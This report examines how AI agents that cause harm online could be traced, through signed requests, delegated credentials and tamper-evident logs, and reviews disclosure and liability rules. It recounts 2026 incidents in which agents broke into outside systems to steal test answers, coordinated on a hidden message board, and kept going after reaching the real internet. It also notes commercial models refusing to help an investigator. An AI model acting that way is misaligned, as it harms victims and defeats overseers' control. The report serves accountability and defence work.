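| AI developer | Prompts, outputs, customer account | Which model ran, and for which customer |
| Ana | Her request and any approvals | What she asked for |
| Review site | Posting records | Which account added the hidden text |

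The hotel, which has the most reason to investigate, starts with little more than an address. It has to go through the cloud provider to reach the agency, and either may refuse to help without a court order.

The agency's log matters most because it can distinguish Ana's request from the stranger's text. It needs to include a copy of the review page as the agent read it, since the stranger can delete the text afterwards. But a log that clears Ana may also show that the agency gave its agent too much freedom, so the agency has a motive to get rid of it.

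### Identifiers and signed requests

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier. The model's name isn't enough, because millions of people may use the same model. An identifier could lead to information such as who operates the agent and whether it has caused incidents before. It would work much like a number plate, which a witness can report without knowing the driver's name.

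A plain label is easy to fake. Programs already name themselves to websites in a line of text, but any program can write "ChatGPT" there. Signed requests make the label harder to forge:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the other at a web address under its own name.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign the name of the website it is visiting, along with the time and an expiry time.
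3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published the general method for signing web requests in 2024, and a specification called Web Bot Auth adapts it to agents. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, though signing remains voluntary. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, checks these signatures, and Visa has used the same method for shopping agents.

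Under Web Bot Auth, the signature must cover the website's name but needn't cover the data that the agent sends. The hotel could therefore show that someone with the agency's key visited at a certain time, but not that this visitor sent the request used to steal the guest list. Signing a hash of the whole request would let the hotel prove that too, if it kept the request and the signature. The signature would normally identify the agency, not Ana.

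### Credentials that name the person represented

Many agents act through a person's own password or logged-in browser, so a website can't tell the person from the agent. Delegated credentials let the website distinguish them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposed extending the systems that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The agent would present three signed tokens, one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and one listing what the user has allowed the agent to do.

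Ana's third token might allow one booking of up to €200 before Friday. If the agent did anything else, the token would be good evidence that she hadn't authorised it. An agent can also pass part of a job to a second agent and give it a narrower credential, which leaves a chain that an investigator can follow back to Ana.

Payments are an early use. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations, the user signs a "mandate" that limits what an agent may buy. A website that enforces such limits can block a hijacked agent. But an agent doesn't have to show a credential if it gets in through a flaw in the website, which is how the agent in the example took the guest list.

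### Logs that reveal changes

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the agency regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, each hash it sends commits the agency to the whole log up to that point.

The agency can also prove that an entry is in the log without revealing other customers' entries. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. A log of a million entries takes about 20 rounds, because each round halves the number of hashes. An outsider who has the final hash needs only the entry and about 20 other hashes to check that the entry is in the log. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose fraudulent website certificates, but no log of agents' actions seems to be used comparably yet.

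None of this helps if the operator leaves out an action or records it falsely. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't reach it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research infrastructure and another company's systems, so a log kept on those machines might not have been safe.

### When the identifier is missing or stolen

An agent that has escaped its controls may not sign its requests, and a criminal has no reason to make an agent sign them. Websites can block unsigned requests to sensitive pages, but if an agent breaks in without signing its requests, investigators have to rely on network addresses, rental records and help from AI developers.

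A developer can search its own logs for the attack. Suppose that its agents take a billion actions a day, or about 11,600 a second, and that one in a million involves the victim's website. If the victim knows the time of the attack to within a second, the expected number of accidental matches is

11,600 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.01.

A match between the victim's records and a developer's would be strong evidence, and a distinctive file name in both would make it stronger. However, the victim needs to know which developers to ask, and the search is impossible if the attacker ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

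A stolen identifier is worse than a missing one because it can implicate an innocent party. A valid signature proves only that someone used the key. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July attack, its agents used login details that other organisations had accidentally exposed on the internet. Tracing those details would have led an investigator to another victim. Credentials that expire within minutes limit the damage, and the real owner's log may show that its machines never signed the request. If a stranger hijacks an agent, though, the identifier is genuine and correctly names an operator who didn't intend the attack.

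### Hugging Face detected the attack but couldn't name the attacker

The July attack was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company detected the intrusion itself and used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions within hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026). When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible. The agents had worked from many short-lived virtual machines and sent their commands through public services, which probably left few lasting addresses to trace.

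According to Willison (2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*), commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and they had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had noticed unexpected behaviour on its side and investigated. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, who might eventually have traced it to OpenAI, but Hugging Face itself couldn't have compelled cloud providers to open their records.

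Earlier monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had started sharing ideas for cheating on a secret message board that spring, and that staff took weeks to notice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review by two employees of the research organisation METR and a contractor, found that agents had also used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack.

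### The Medicare breach took 83 days to report

The agent in the Australian case first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then found a way to make the server behind a Medicare statistics portal carry out its commands. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Emails released by the government show how slowly the news travelled:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
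|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Finding it took the longest, but the company then took another 29 days to tell the victim. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours.

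Services Australia probably couldn't have traced the agent on its own. It started investigating only after OpenAI emailed it, and its staff then needed several days to confirm the flaw the email described. An identifier in the server's log would have helped only if someone had been checking the log.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other AI developers to carry out similar reviews.

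ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that none of the three victims had noticed the intrusions. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed, and dates the earliest of these intrusions to April. By either account, at least two victims couldn't have begun to trace the agent.

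A fourth case, from January, went undiscovered until August. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find all four, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026).

In these cases, the company running the tests may also bear responsibility. Irregular, an outside company, ran the three tests that Anthropic disclosed in July. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open. ABC News reports that the older models continued even after finding evidence that they had reached the real internet, while the newest one stopped. The evaluator, the developer and the model's training could all have contributed to what happened.

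In August 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at the three companies involved the same evaluator. That link gives investigators a lead, but it doesn't establish who detected the Meta incident or how long it took to trace.

In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the operator's own records identified the agent. A signature on everything leaving a test network might have let Hugging Face contact OpenAI sooner, though not if the agents were already working from outside machines. Live monitoring by the operators would probably have helped more, because most victims noticed nothing.

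The known cases also come from companies that searched their records and published what they found. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Investigators may not confirm all of these as break-ins, but with so many under investigation, the published cases are probably a small part of the problem.

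### Who must disclose, and who must pay

Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken far too long to report the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and promised to help governments and developers work out how to disclose such incidents. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

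Existing disclosure rules fit these cases poorly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. But a loss of control over a model counts as one only if someone dies or is injured, which would exclude a breach like the one in Australia. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model. The five days start when the company learns of the breach, so the deadline wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare case. Both reports also go to a regulator, but the victim needs to know too.

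Liability is unsettled partly because criminal hacking laws usually require intent. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. A victim could sue for negligence, but the developer would hold most of the evidence about whether it took reasonable care.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The victim would have less need to prove what the developer intended, but would still have to show whose model it was. Dividing the blame would be much harder for the theft of the guest list than in the Medicare case, where OpenAI had built the model and was running it for its own purposes. Liability could discourage companies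 from searching old records for break-ins that nobody else has noticed, unless the law punishes late discovery or rewards early disclosure.

The European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models. It plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the law would be weakest before a model's release, when developers switch off its safeguards.

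### How much identification to require

If every website could read an agent's identifier, websites could track what a person uses the agent to do across the internet. Someone who uses an agent to look up a medical condition, contact a journalist or find a shelter from a violent partner may have good reason to stay anonymous. Strict identification rules could also let a few large companies decide whose agents may use the web, and could lock out people who run open-weight models at home.

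As a compromise, the signature could name only the operator, who would keep the user's identity private unless a court ordered its release. This would have been enough for the 2026 incidents, in which the operator was a company that could be held responsible for its agents. The compromise protects users less if their government can easily obtain such orders, and the operator's records could leak.

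Another option is an anonymous token, which proves that a trusted issuer has approved a website's visitor without revealing the visitor's identity. Apple devices already use such tokens to let people skip some CAPTCHAs. A website can use them to limit how many requests it accepts, but not to identify the user of an agent that does damage.

The requirement could therefore depend on what the agent is trying to do. Reading a public page could need no identifier, while spending money or changing someone's records could need a credential traceable to a person or company. Criminals would still avoid identifying themselves wherever they could, so the main benefits would be faster contact with operators after accidents and fewer anonymous agents in places where they can do harm.
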